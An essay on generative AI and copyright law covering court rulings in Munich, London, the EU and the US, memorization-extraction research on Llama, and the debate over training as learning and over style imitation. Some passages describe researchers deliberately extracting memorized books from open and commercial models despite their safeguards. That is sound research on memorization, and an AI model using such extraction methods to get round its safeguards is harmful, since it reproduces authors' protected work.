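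The same Munich chamber went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose program generates songs. The judges ordered Suno to pay damages, Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* for the newspaper *taz*. The case concerned six compositions, and Conventus Law lists "reproduction through memorisation in the model" among the acts that the judges prohibited. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3, which discards some detail but is still a copy of the original.

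In the London case, Getty originally complained about both the training of Stable Diffusion and the pictures it produced. During the trial, Getty dropped the training claim because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped the claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts. The main copyright claim left was about importing. UK law forbids a business to bring an "infringing copy" of a work into the country, and British users could download Stable Diffusion.

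Getty relied on the statute's definition of "infringing copy", which includes an imported article if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Making Stable Diffusion involved copying Getty's photographs during training, so Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy even if no photograph remained in it. Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file of weights, but held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. A memory chip is an infringing copy while it holds a protected work, even for a moment, but she found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held one.

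The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they appear to, although The Freelance, a magazine for journalists, considers them directly contradictory. Getty did not argue in the London case that its photographs were stored in the weights, so Smith did not have to consider the training images that researchers have extracted from Stable Diffusion. She decided that a model which stores no copies is not an infringing copy, while the Munich judges found that the model in their case did store some, so both conclusions could be correct. The courts do describe the technology differently. Smith treated the weights as the product of patterns learned in training, as if that ruled out storage, whereas the Munich judges saw that a learned pattern can be detailed enough to amount to a stored text.

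In November 2026, Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If the court accepts Getty's reading of the statute, a model could be an infringing copy under British law without anyone extracting a picture from it.

American judges have not yet ruled on whether a model contains a copy of a particular work it has memorized. They have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026).

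### How much of a book a model can return

Nine songs are a small sample, and GEMA chose them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), by A. Feder Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, reports a broader study of more than a dozen models, including several versions of Meta's Llama. The researchers tested them on books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, many of them in copyright, that several companies have used for training. Because anyone can download these models' weights, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a given passage without waiting for a model to generate it.

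They took a passage of 100 tokens from a book and gave the model the first 50. Then they calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. After that they moved a little further along and repeated the calculation, until they had covered the whole book. The probability P of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Small differences in the probability of each token become very large over a passage. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.99, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so most attempts will produce it. At 0.9 per token, the probability is about 1 in 194. At 0.5, which would still be impressive for predicting the next token of a novel, it is less than one in a quadrillion.

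This is why the calculation is better evidence than a few trial prompts. Someone who tried the 1-in-194 passage ten times would probably not see it and might conclude that the model hadn't memorized it. If a company handled a thousand such requests, its model would produce the passage about five times.

The researchers' strictest definition counted a passage as memorized only if its probability was at least one half, which means an average of about 0.986 per token. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, met this standard for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel. A Llama model of similar size from early 2023 met it for only about 4 percent.

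The researchers arrived at the 42 percent by supplying the 50 tokens that came before each passage, so the figure doesn't mean a reader could get two-fifths of the novel just by asking for it. But in a later experiment, they gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first line of the first chapter and, by always following the most probable continuations, obtained almost the entire book, nearly word for word. The model had also memorized most of George Orwell's *1984*.

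Most of the other books were barely memorized. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the share at the same threshold was 0.13 percent. Kadrey is the first named plaintiff in a well-known copyright suit against Meta, but he has much less of this kind of evidence than J. K. Rowling would. This difference complicates lawsuits on behalf of thousands of authors, which depend on the authors having similar claims.

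Repetition probably explains much of the difference, as it did with the pictures in Stable Diffusion. People quote popular novels in reviews, on fan sites and in student essays. Here too, the weights have room for a few works in full but not for the whole collection. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and the version with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, has less than a tenth of a bit of storage per training token.

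Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually keep its weights private and add safeguards against long quotations. In experiments published in 2026, researchers still extracted long passages from several commercial models, and in some cases most of a book. The amounts again varied greatly between books and between models. Because specialists were deliberately trying to extract text, the results are evidence of what the weights retain, but little evidence of how often ordinary customers receive a page from an existing novel.

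### What a verbatim completion proves

Such a result does not prove that the company trained its model on the book. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Ken Liu and colleagues trained language models from scratch and noted which passages from the training data the models could complete word for word. They then removed those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete many of the removed passages.

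The meaning of "removed" partly explains this. Researchers often count a text as part of the training data if a long run of its tokens, say 50 in a row, appears there. A filter built on this rule misses a copy in which someone has changed a word every few lines. It also misses short quotations, even if together they cover the whole text. Liu and colleagues then exploited these gaps by building training data that contained no long run of a target text. For example, they cut the text into short overlapping scraps, left out words or changed capital letters. Models trained on this material could still complete the target.

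A model's ability to complete a passage doesn't prove that the company that trained it had a full copy of the work. The model might have pieced together a famous chapter from quotations on many websites. An author who wants to show that a company downloaded a pirated copy of her novel will need other evidence, such as the company's records.

The experiment gives much less support to the claim that a model contains no copy. The scraps came from the target text, and the model had retained enough of them, in the right order, to reconstruct it. Copyright law protects people who arrive at the same words independently, but someone who reassembled a poem from other people's quotations could hardly claim to have done that. Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files are in the Computer* defines memorization as a property of a specific training item. The results show a problem with this definition, because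 a text that never appeared whole in the training data would not strictly qualify as memorized, even though the model can produce it just as well.

A model can produce some texts without having memorized them. If it has learned to count, it can continue a list of consecutive numbers it has never seen. But knowing English is not enough to reproduce a chapter of Harry Potter. Even if a model not trained on the book guessed well enough to give each correct token a probability of 0.3, its chance of getting 50 in a row would be about 7 in 10²⁷. This is also why the Munich judges could rule out coincidence without understanding how the network works internally.

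### Compression, blurred and sharp

Several writers have described language models as compressing their training data rather than learning from it, which seems to imply that the models only copy, since a compressed file is a copy. The best-known version is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, which begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. When employees copied a floor plan on which three rooms had different areas, the copy was perfectly legible but gave all three areas as 14.13 square meters. To save memory, the machine stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and the three labels were similar enough that it used one image for all of them.

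Chiang proposed that ChatGPT is a similar kind of compression applied to the text of the web. It keeps much of the information but not the exact words, and it fills the gaps with plausible text. In his view, a chatbot's invented facts are like the area on the floor plan. He also thought the rewording makes the program seem to understand more than it does, because a student who restates a lecture in new words seems to understand it better than one who recites it.

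Reisner drew a harsher conclusion after the extraction experiments, arguing in The Atlantic that large language models copy rather than learn, and that "compression" is the accurate name for what happens in training. His view differs from that of Chiang, who expected the exact words to be lost. The experiments showed that for some books they are not.

Any program that predicts text can also literally compress it, by giving short codes to probable tokens and long codes to improbable ones. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the training penalty from earlier in a different unit. The fewer extra bits someone with the model and the preceding text needs to recover a passage, the more of the passage is already in the model. A passage of 50 tokens takes up roughly 1,600 bits when stored as plain characters. With the model and the preceding text, recovering it takes less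 than one bit if the model gives each token a probability of 0.99, about 7.6 bits at 0.9, and about 87 at 0.3.

In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag calls the comparison between language models and compression "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". Most people know compression from MP3s, JPEGs and ZIP files, which they treat as equivalent to the originals. He quotes a hearing in a lawsuit against Anthropic, where a lawyer said the authors' expert thought the model was repeating its training data "over and over". Sag objects that an MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every recording, following rules its designers chose in advance, whereas nobody chose or can reliably predict what a language model keeps verbatim. He thinks "abstraction" or "learning" would describe the process just as correctly.

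The figures for Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* support Sag. A JPEG loses a little detail across the whole photograph, whereas Llama 3.1 70B retains a few books in detail and only general patterns from the rest. Showing a judge those few books therefore proves nothing about the others. But Sag's argument doesn't show that the model holds no copies. If Rowling sued, "compressed copy" would be a fair description of what the model holds of her first novel.

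Compression is also a poor argument against learning, because a program can compress data by learning the rules behind it. In his own essay, Chiang imagines a text file with a million examples of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and says the best way to compress it is to work out the rules of arithmetic. When he wrote the essay, he thought chatbots' mistakes with large numbers showed they hadn't done this. Even if he was right about those chatbots, a model may compress some of its training data by keeping the words and some by finding the rule.

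### Whether there is a copy before anyone asks

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a language model that has memorized *1984* contains the novel, even though no one will find it by opening the file of weights and reading the numbers. A one-line prompt cannot contain a novel, so if the novel comes out, nearly all of it must have been in the model. US law defines a copy as a material object from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work, with the aid of a machine if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work can meet this definition before anyone types a prompt.

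Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, disagree. They accept that weights hold information about training data, but think that this alone is not enough to make them a copy. An encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key holds as much information as the unencrypted version, yet they doubt that it counts as a copy. Researchers have also reconstructed pictures from scans of people's brain activity, and hardly anyone would conclude that the viewer's brain contained a copy of the picture. In both the brain experiments and many extraction experiments, they say, the people doing the reconstructing contribute a great deal themselves. For instance, Cooper and colleagues got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model by putting in other passages of the book, and Getty got its trademark to appear in Stable Diffusion's pictures by imitating the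 wording of its own captions.

This objection is strong against some experiments and weak against others. A test that supplies half of the text shows less than one that supplies only a title. But the ChatGPT users in the GEMA case supplied roughly a title, and the researchers who recovered Harry Potter supplied one line, so the text was easy to retrieve in both cases.

Haviv and colleagues' stronger argument is that memorization and infringement can each occur without the other. A model can memorize something that nobody owns. For example, Authors Alliance asked two commercial image generators for the *Mona Lisa*, which has been free to copy for centuries, and got recognizable versions of it. A model's output can also infringe without reproducing a single sentence. The law protects a news report mostly against near-literal copying, but it protects a novel's developed characters and plot even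 if someone retells them in other words. A search for 50 matching tokens would miss such a retelling. Haviv and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine outputs for the things copyright protects, and to stop treating a successful extraction as proof of infringement.

Lemley and Cooper take a position between these two. They expect American courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Llama 3.1 70B would then contain a copy of the first Harry Potter novel but not of *Sandman Slim*. A general claim that models store their training data, or that they store only patterns, would not be enough in court, and each author would have to produce evidence about a particular book.

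Oddly, under this test a model becomes a copy of a book once somebody finds an easier way to extract it, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Judges would also have to decide what counts as straightforward. A chance of 0.61 surely does, but a chance of 1 in 194 might count for a service with millions of users and not for a single reader. For a commercial chatbot, they would also need to decide whether to take the company's filters into account. Lemley and Cooper themselves call the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, though the test does have the merit of following what the experiments measure.

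Their article also explains the word "memorization". They regret the term because it seems to compare the model to a student preparing for an exam. In machine learning, however, it is a technical term and, they insist, not a metaphor. It means only that someone can get the text out of the model. It isn't anthropomorphic, because it doesn't imply that the model experiences remembering.

The human sense of "memorization" would have helped OpenAI, since people may learn as many songs by heart as they like and no court treats a singer's memory as an infringing copy. GEMA won with the technical sense, in which memorization happens to an object that a company makes and distributes. Anyone who defends a model by saying that it only remembers songs, as a person does, needs to explain why the law should treat a file like a person's memory.

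### Copying an article the model never memorized

A chatbot can also reproduce a text that was never in its weights. Google's chatbot Gemini, for example, can search the web while it prepares an answer, fetch a news article and add it to the model's input. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes its reply using that input, so it can copy from the article even if Google never used the article for training.

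The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over Gemini's answers. A Budapest court then referred questions to the Court of Justice. Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* reports that one question was whether training a chatbot by "learning and modelling linguistic patterns" from protected works is an act of reproduction.

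At the hearing, one of the judges asked Google's lawyers whether they accepted that there was a risk of "textual memorization". According to Hong, who covered the hearing for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer conceded that it cannot be ruled out completely in statistical systems, but said there was no evidence of it in this case and explained that the model "constructs text probabilistically". That description is accurate but doesn't address the judge's concern, because Llama 3.1 70B also constructs text probabilistically when it reproduces Harry Potter, with probabilities close to 1.

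Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to give the court independent advice, published his view of the case on November 3, 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing indicated that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, though he still answers them. He thinks training involves acts of reproduction but that the exception for text and data mining generally permits them. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that publishers can opt out of that exception.

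Szpunar applied copyright's long-standing distinction between expression and facts to the chatbot's answers. A publisher's right covers the form in which an article tells the news, but anyone may use the facts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, two considerations decide whether Google needs permission. One is whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. The other is whether the answer recognizably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that a reader no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them.

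Like Company's example was an article about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarize it, the summary described a special pool 25 meters long, 15 meters wide and 5 meters deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic meters. It added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. Rijo reports that none of this was in the article. The volume also doesn't match the dimensions, since a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic meters. Szpunar thought that this answer probably did not infringe the publisher's right. The judges are not bound by his advice and have yet to decide.

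## Two judges on whether training is like learning to write

A company that trains a language model on books has to copy them first, regardless of what the weights retain afterwards. In the United States, companies that do this without permission usually rely on fair use, the rule that excuses some copying of protected works. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. For the first, they mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

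In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California applied these factors to language models and ruled two days apart. Both ruled for the company on training, which they found transformative. But they disagreed sharply about whether training a model is like teaching a person to write.

### The aspiring writer and the schoolchildren

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote the first ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Three authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Alsup assumed, in the authors' favor, that Anthropic's models had memorized their books almost word for word. But Anthropic had placed filtering software between the models and users, and the authors did not claim that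 Claude had ever shown anyone an infringing passage.

The authors argued that training Claude's models was like training any person to read and write, so they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but rejected their conclusion. He replied that nobody has to pay again each time they remember a book or draw on it to write something new, so authors can't forbid learning as such. Under the first fair use factor, he found the training highly transformative and compared the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", who reads to create something different.

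Alsup used a second comparison for the fourth factor, the effect on the market. The authors had predicted an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed they were right, but said their complaint was no different from complaining about "training schoolchildren to write well", which also produces competitors. In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Judge Vince Chhabria wrote the second ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. He found training transformative because Meta had copied the books for a different purpose. People read novels and memoirs for entertainment or education, but they use Llama to edit emails, translate passages or write computer code. He reached this finding without comparing Llama to a reader.

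On the fourth factor, Chhabria called Alsup's schoolchildren an "inapt analogy" because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity they would otherwise take. If a model were trained on biographies, he wrote, Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson might lose theirs, and fewer people would then write such books. He therefore expected that companies would usually need permission to train on copyrighted works. But Meta won because the thirteen authors had barely made this argument and had offered no evidence for it. Chhabria stressed that his ruling affected only those thirteen.

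### Testing the argument step by step

The legal scholar Michiel Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, reads Alsup's ruling as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Learning is free, in the sense that copyright does not restrict it.
2. Training an AI model is learning.
3. So training an AI model is free.

Donald Trump made much the same argument in a July 2025 speech that Smit quotes. He said that people may read an article and learn from it, so "we have to allow AI to use that pool of knowledge" without negotiating thousands of contracts.

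The first premise is true of reading a work, but not of copying it in order to learn from it. Someone who has read a thriller may remember it, work out how the author built the suspense and write a rival thriller without asking permission. But a medical student who photocopies an entire textbook to learn from it may still be infringing copyright. Alsup discussed an older case in which employees of the oil company Texaco kept copies of scientific articles in their personal desk libraries, and the courts held that those copies infringed. The fair use statute names teaching, scholarship and research among the purposes that can justify copying, but judges still have to weigh the four factors.

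Alsup compared a model to a reader, and he expected Anthropic to pay for books as readers do. He wrote that people may have to pay to get hold of a text, and he held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion, mostly because of that library. Chhabria rejected the human comparison but was more lenient about pirated books. He judged Meta's downloads from pirate sites by their eventual purpose, which was training, and found them transformative as well.

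Training always involves copying, so the argument needs a stronger first premise, that anyone may freely copy a work to learn from it. Neither judge accepted that as a general rule.

The second premise depends on what "learning" means. A model does learn in the sense that training makes it better at handling new texts. But people find the first premise obvious because they are thinking of human readers. Chhabria pointed out that a model learns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, which "is not how a human reads a book".

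The argument works only if "learning" means the same thing in both premises. If it means improving through exposure to examples, the second premise is true, but the first needs a new defense, because the freedom of human readers doesn't show that every such process should be free. If it means what human readers do, the first premise holds, but nobody has shown that the second is true.

Smit thinks the second premise is a metaphor that Alsup took literally. He considers the premise false and concludes that the argument fails. He admits that people who think of the brain as a kind of computer would disagree, and he does not try to refute them. Calling the premise a metaphor seems too quick to me, since models do learn in the thinner sense, but he is right that it is the weak part of the argument. Even if the premise is false and this argument fails, training could still be fair use for other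 reasons.

### From the machine back to the human

Smit also noticed that Alsup uses the comparison in both directions. Alsup first reasons from people to machines, arguing that people may learn freely, so models may too. Then he reasons from machines back to people. If authors could charge for training a model, by the same logic they could charge schoolchildren for learning to write. That would be outrageous, so they can't charge for training a model. Smit calls this a "reverse reductio", after the *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by deriving an absurd result from it.

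The absurd result follows only if the child and the model don't differ in any relevant way. Laws often restrict a machine without restricting a person who does something similar. People in a cinema may watch a film and remember every scene, but someone who records it can't defend the recording by comparing the camera to a viewer. A judge could likewise require Anthropic to pay for training without requiring children to pay for learning to write.

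Alsup's reply was fairer to the authors in his case than this suggests. They had claimed both that training a model is like training a person and that they could forbid it. Together, these claims imply that they could forbid teaching a person to write, so Alsup was entitled to point out the absurdity. But his reply doesn't work against someone like Chhabria, who denies the likeness.

### What the comparison has to get right

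The best way to defend Alsup is to drop the claim that models learn as people do. An analogy only requires two things to be alike in the respects that matter to the question. Copyright law is concerned with what someone takes from a work and what the public then receives, not with what happens in a reader's brain. An aspiring novelist takes things from other people's books that copyright doesn't protect, such as grammar, techniques and plot devices, and publishes new sentences. If Claude's users also receive only new sentences, a judge might treat the two cases alike, however differently Claude and the novelist learn.

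Smit considers this defense in a footnote, saying that Alsup may have thought the two kinds of learning similar enough to treat the same, but should then have explained why. Alsup explained more than this suggests. He cited the part of the Copyright Act that leaves methods, concepts and principles unprotected, and he repeatedly noted the absence of infringing output, writing that it would have been a different case if infringing passages had reached users. He also went through all four factors and counted one of them, the nature of the books, against Anthropic, rather than concluding, as the three-step argument does, that training lies outside copyright law.

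The defense works better for the comparison to an aspiring writer than for the one to schoolchildren. Alsup used the schoolchildren to answer a question about the market, where speed and quantity could matter. A school class may produce one or two published novelists decades later, while millions of people with chatbots can each have a draft of a novel the same day.

Alsup's answer is that the number of competing works a model can produce makes no difference, because copyright law does not count competition from new, non-infringing works as a harm. If he is right about the law, his argument doesn't need the comparison between models and schoolchildren. The comparison can't support his argument if he is wrong, because the number of works would then matter, and a model can produce far more of them than schoolchildren can. The judges' real disagreement is therefore about what counts as harm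 to a market, and they could settle it without deciding whether a model learns.

Chhabria calls the harm "market dilution". He argues that copyright exists to give people a reason to create, and that biographers who can no longer sell books lose that reason even if the competing books copy none of their sentences. Alsup argues that the law is meant to encourage new works and has never protected authors from competition. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) criticizes Chhabria's prediction, saying that AI has so far tended to help people research and create rather than replace them.

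Dilution would also be hard for an individual author to prove. Smit, discussing European law, asks how one author can show that her book caused the damage if a company has trained a model on millions of works. A model trained without her biography of Johnson would probably compete with it just as well. All the biographers together would have a better case, since without their books the model might not write passable biographies at all.

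### The comparison in the authors' hands

A group of copyright law professors filed a brief supporting the authors in *Kadrey*. They accepted that training is like human reading but drew the opposite conclusion. The professors argued that people have always read books to learn from them and picked up patterns that run through many works. If a model's training resembles this, Meta used the books for one of their ordinary purposes, so the use was not transformative. They added that the human use of works to gain knowledge or skills "has never been sufficient for a finding of fair use". They therefore accepted the second premise of the three-step argument but rejected the first.

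Chhabria rejected their comparison too. Besides noting that a model and a person read differently, he pointed out that Meta had built a tool anyone can use to write, rather than just giving the books to one student. Such a tool could multiply creative expression far more than teaching individuals would. This ability to multiply works counted in Meta's favor under the first factor, but it also threatened the authors' market under the fourth. Showing that a model is unlike a person therefore doesn't by itself help either side.

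Smit thinks the best explanation for the contrasting rulings is that Alsup accepted the dominant metaphor, that training is like learning, and Chhabria rejected it. This fits their disagreement on the fourth fair use factor but not their agreement on the first, where both found training transformative. Chhabria's order also describes how language models "learn to understand language", but he did not treat that description as a reason to let Meta copy books.

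The US Copyright Office had rejected the analogy a few weeks before either ruling, in the pre-publication version of its report *Generative AI Training* (May 2025). It raised the same objection to the first premise as the professors did, arguing that a student can't claim fair use for copying every book in a library just because the purpose is education. A computer, it said, should not get more freedom to copy than a student. It also argued that human learning differs from training in ways that matter to copyright. People keep imperfect impressions of what they read, shaped by their own personalities and memories, whereas training uses perfect copies and produces a model that can generate works at superhuman speed and scale.

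The point about scale is sound, but the contrast between imperfect impressions and perfect copies is weaker. The training data contains perfect copies, but the model's weights retain most books far less exactly. Although the Office rejected the analogy, it expected that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative. It also shared Chhabria's concern about dilution. Its report is advisory, so judges are free to ignore it.

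### An appeals court rules against a search engine

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the AI company. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, published at the end of September 2026.

Ross, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion. To train the search engine, Ross obtained about 25,000 memos from a contractor. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages labeled by how well they answered it. The memo writers used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that Ross had infringed the copyright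 in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use.

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's program "had to learn" which opinions answered a question, and she evidently saw no conflict between calling the training learning and ruling against Ross. The finished search engine didn't show users any headnotes, but Ross lost because it had used Thomson Reuters's material for a highly similar purpose, to build a direct competitor. Alsup's emphasis on clean output therefore doesn't support a general rule that training is fair whenever customers never see the copied text.

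Montgomery-Reeves herself pointed out some of the ruling's limits. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's AI was not generative, because it only returned existing passages and created no new expression. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had listed other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are less creative than novels, and Ross competed more directly with Westlaw than a chatbot competes with any particular book. In *Bartz*, Alsup had already used the first of these distinctions as a reason not to follow the trial judge's ruling against Ross. Courts in California also don't have to follow the Third Circuit.

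The opinion may still influence them. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, an organization of creators, takes that view. Much depends on how a judge describes a chatbot's purpose. If its purpose is to respond to any request, it has little in common with a biography. But if the judge considers each thing it does separately, writing biographies is one of them, and Anthropic's position would be closer to Ross's.

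### Song lyrics and the case Alsup did not have

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers say that Claude has given users their lyrics, an issue that was missing from *Bartz*. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule, without a trial, that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs by training on them and by producing them, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that training on lyrics is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The Munich court had rejected OpenAI's similar argument about users.

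Anthropic can't defend these outputs well by comparing Claude to a human. A singer who knows 499 songs by heart still needs permission to publish the words in a book, even if she learned them honestly. If Claude is like a reader who aspires to write, the same rule should apply when it writes out somebody else's song.

Anthropic had argued that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics, and the publishers also tried to use this against it. In August they said that it defeats the fair use defense, and that Claude's lyric outputs show why the company copied the lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). In *Bartz*, Alsup thought a version of this argument was one of the authors' stronger points, since copying is harder to justify when the copyist could have managed without the work. He rejected it because a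 model needs an enormous number of texts, so using any one of them is about as reasonable as using another. His reasoning fits a work whose text the model never reproduces, but it is less convincing for a song whose lyrics users can get from Claude, because that particular work clearly matters.

Lee held two hearings on these questions in October 2026. At the first, she seemed open to Anthropic's defense and said AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also asked how to divide up the case. At the second, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

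Her question about categories is a better starting point than whether Claude learns. If Claude supplies a full lyric on request, it may replace the original for someone who wants the words. A mash-up of many songs is less likely to do so, though it could still infringe if it keeps a recognizable verse. When Claude helps with a spreadsheet, it produces no lyrics, but the same training contributed to the answer. Lee could find the training fair and some of the outputs unfair. Neither Alsup nor Chhabria had occasion to do that.

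No fair use decision in *Concord* had been reported by early December 2026. In a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that the publishers may amend their complaint.

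## Pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli and of living illustrators

A judge can compare a song lyric from Claude with the original line by line. But many illustrators complain that people use image generators to make pictures that look like their own work without copying any particular picture.

In October 2022, a Reddit user released a version of Stable Diffusion that imitated the drawings of Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles. Anyone could download it. Baio (2022) interviewed both Mengert and the Reddit user for *Invasive Diffusion*.

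The user was Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada who hoped to make comic books. He used DreamBooth, a technique that Google researchers had devised for adding a new person, object or style to an existing image generator. It works by fine-tuning, or continuing a model's training on a small new collection, in this case 32 of Mengert's illustrations. Kalu linked the illustrations to the phrase "holliemengert artstyle". Anyone who added that phrase to "illustration of a princess in the forest" would get a new picture of a princess that looked like Mengert's work. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than two dollars.

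Mengert found it invasive that a tool she knew nothing about had her name on it. She would have refused permission to use her drawings, and for some of them she couldn't have given it, because they belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House. She also doubted that the model had captured her style. It could mimic brush textures and pick up some colors and shapes, but she called these "the most surface-level area of art". She prided herself on expressions and characters that people could relate to, and she didn't see the model making the decisions she would have made.

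Kalu thought that what he had done was legal and that nobody can copyright a style. He compared the model to someone "trying to recall a vivid memory from your past" and said it didn't make collages. But when Baio asked whether an artist should have a say, Kalu hesitated and conceded that the model used artists' work to replace them. After hearing how Mengert felt, he took her name off the model. Two days later he released another one, trained on 40 pictures by the comic book artist James Daly III.

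### The Ghibli pictures of March 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, and users began turning photographs and memes into images resembling stills from the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a Ghibli-style portrait of himself as his profile picture. The White House posted a Ghibli-style image of an immigration officer arresting a weeping woman.

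OpenAI had said it would be cautious about imitating individual artists. ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for a living artist's style but allow "broader studio styles", Fortune (2025) reported. This distinction is hard to apply to Ghibli, because people associate the studio's look with its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who is still alive. ChatGPT was also inconsistent. When journalists tested it for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some requests for Ghibli pictures triggered a copyright warning and others succeeded. OpenAI later became stricter about prose, and in July 2026 it stopped ChatGPT from writing "in the style of" famous authors, living or dead, according to Euronews' *Copyright win* (2026).

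Critics of the trend circulated a clip in which Miyazaki calls an AI technology "an insult to life itself". The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) notes that the clip dates from 2016, so he was talking about a different system. The studio said nothing during the trend. In *Studio Ghibli producer ignored the “Ghibli-style” AI art trend*, Zotomayor (2026) reports that its producer Toshio Suzuki later explained he had expected people to get bored. GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend* reports that Miyazaki's son Goro, also a director, said the studio hadn't thought much of it but would object if someone made a lot of money this way. A famous studio probably has less to lose from imitators than a freelance illustrator does.

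### Having a style, applying it and matching it

People say that ChatGPT has the Ghibli style, applies it, or makes pictures that match it. A picture matches a style if it shares the style's recognizable features, and people can check this without knowing how the picture was made. To apply a style, a system must also carry those features over to subjects the artist never drew. Kalu's model did this with princesses, and ChatGPT does it whenever it redraws a user's holiday photograph. Both systems therefore apply a style in the sense of a pattern, whether or not anything in them counts as thinking.

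The claim that the Ghibli style is ChatGPT's own is harder to defend. ChatGPT will draw a garden in the Ghibli style and then redraw it as pop art, so the user's request determines which style appears. A style that appeared without anyone requesting it would be a better candidate for ChatGPT's own.

The style belongs to the people who formed it in the sense that it is their personal achievement. Leitch and Chen argue in *Unlimited Editions* (2025) that style is more than visual appearance, because artists arrive at it by struggling with their influences and with technical limits. The Impressionists, for example, used loose, visible brushstrokes partly because they painted outdoors and had to work quickly before the light changed. An image generator can reproduce the brushstrokes without working under that constraint.

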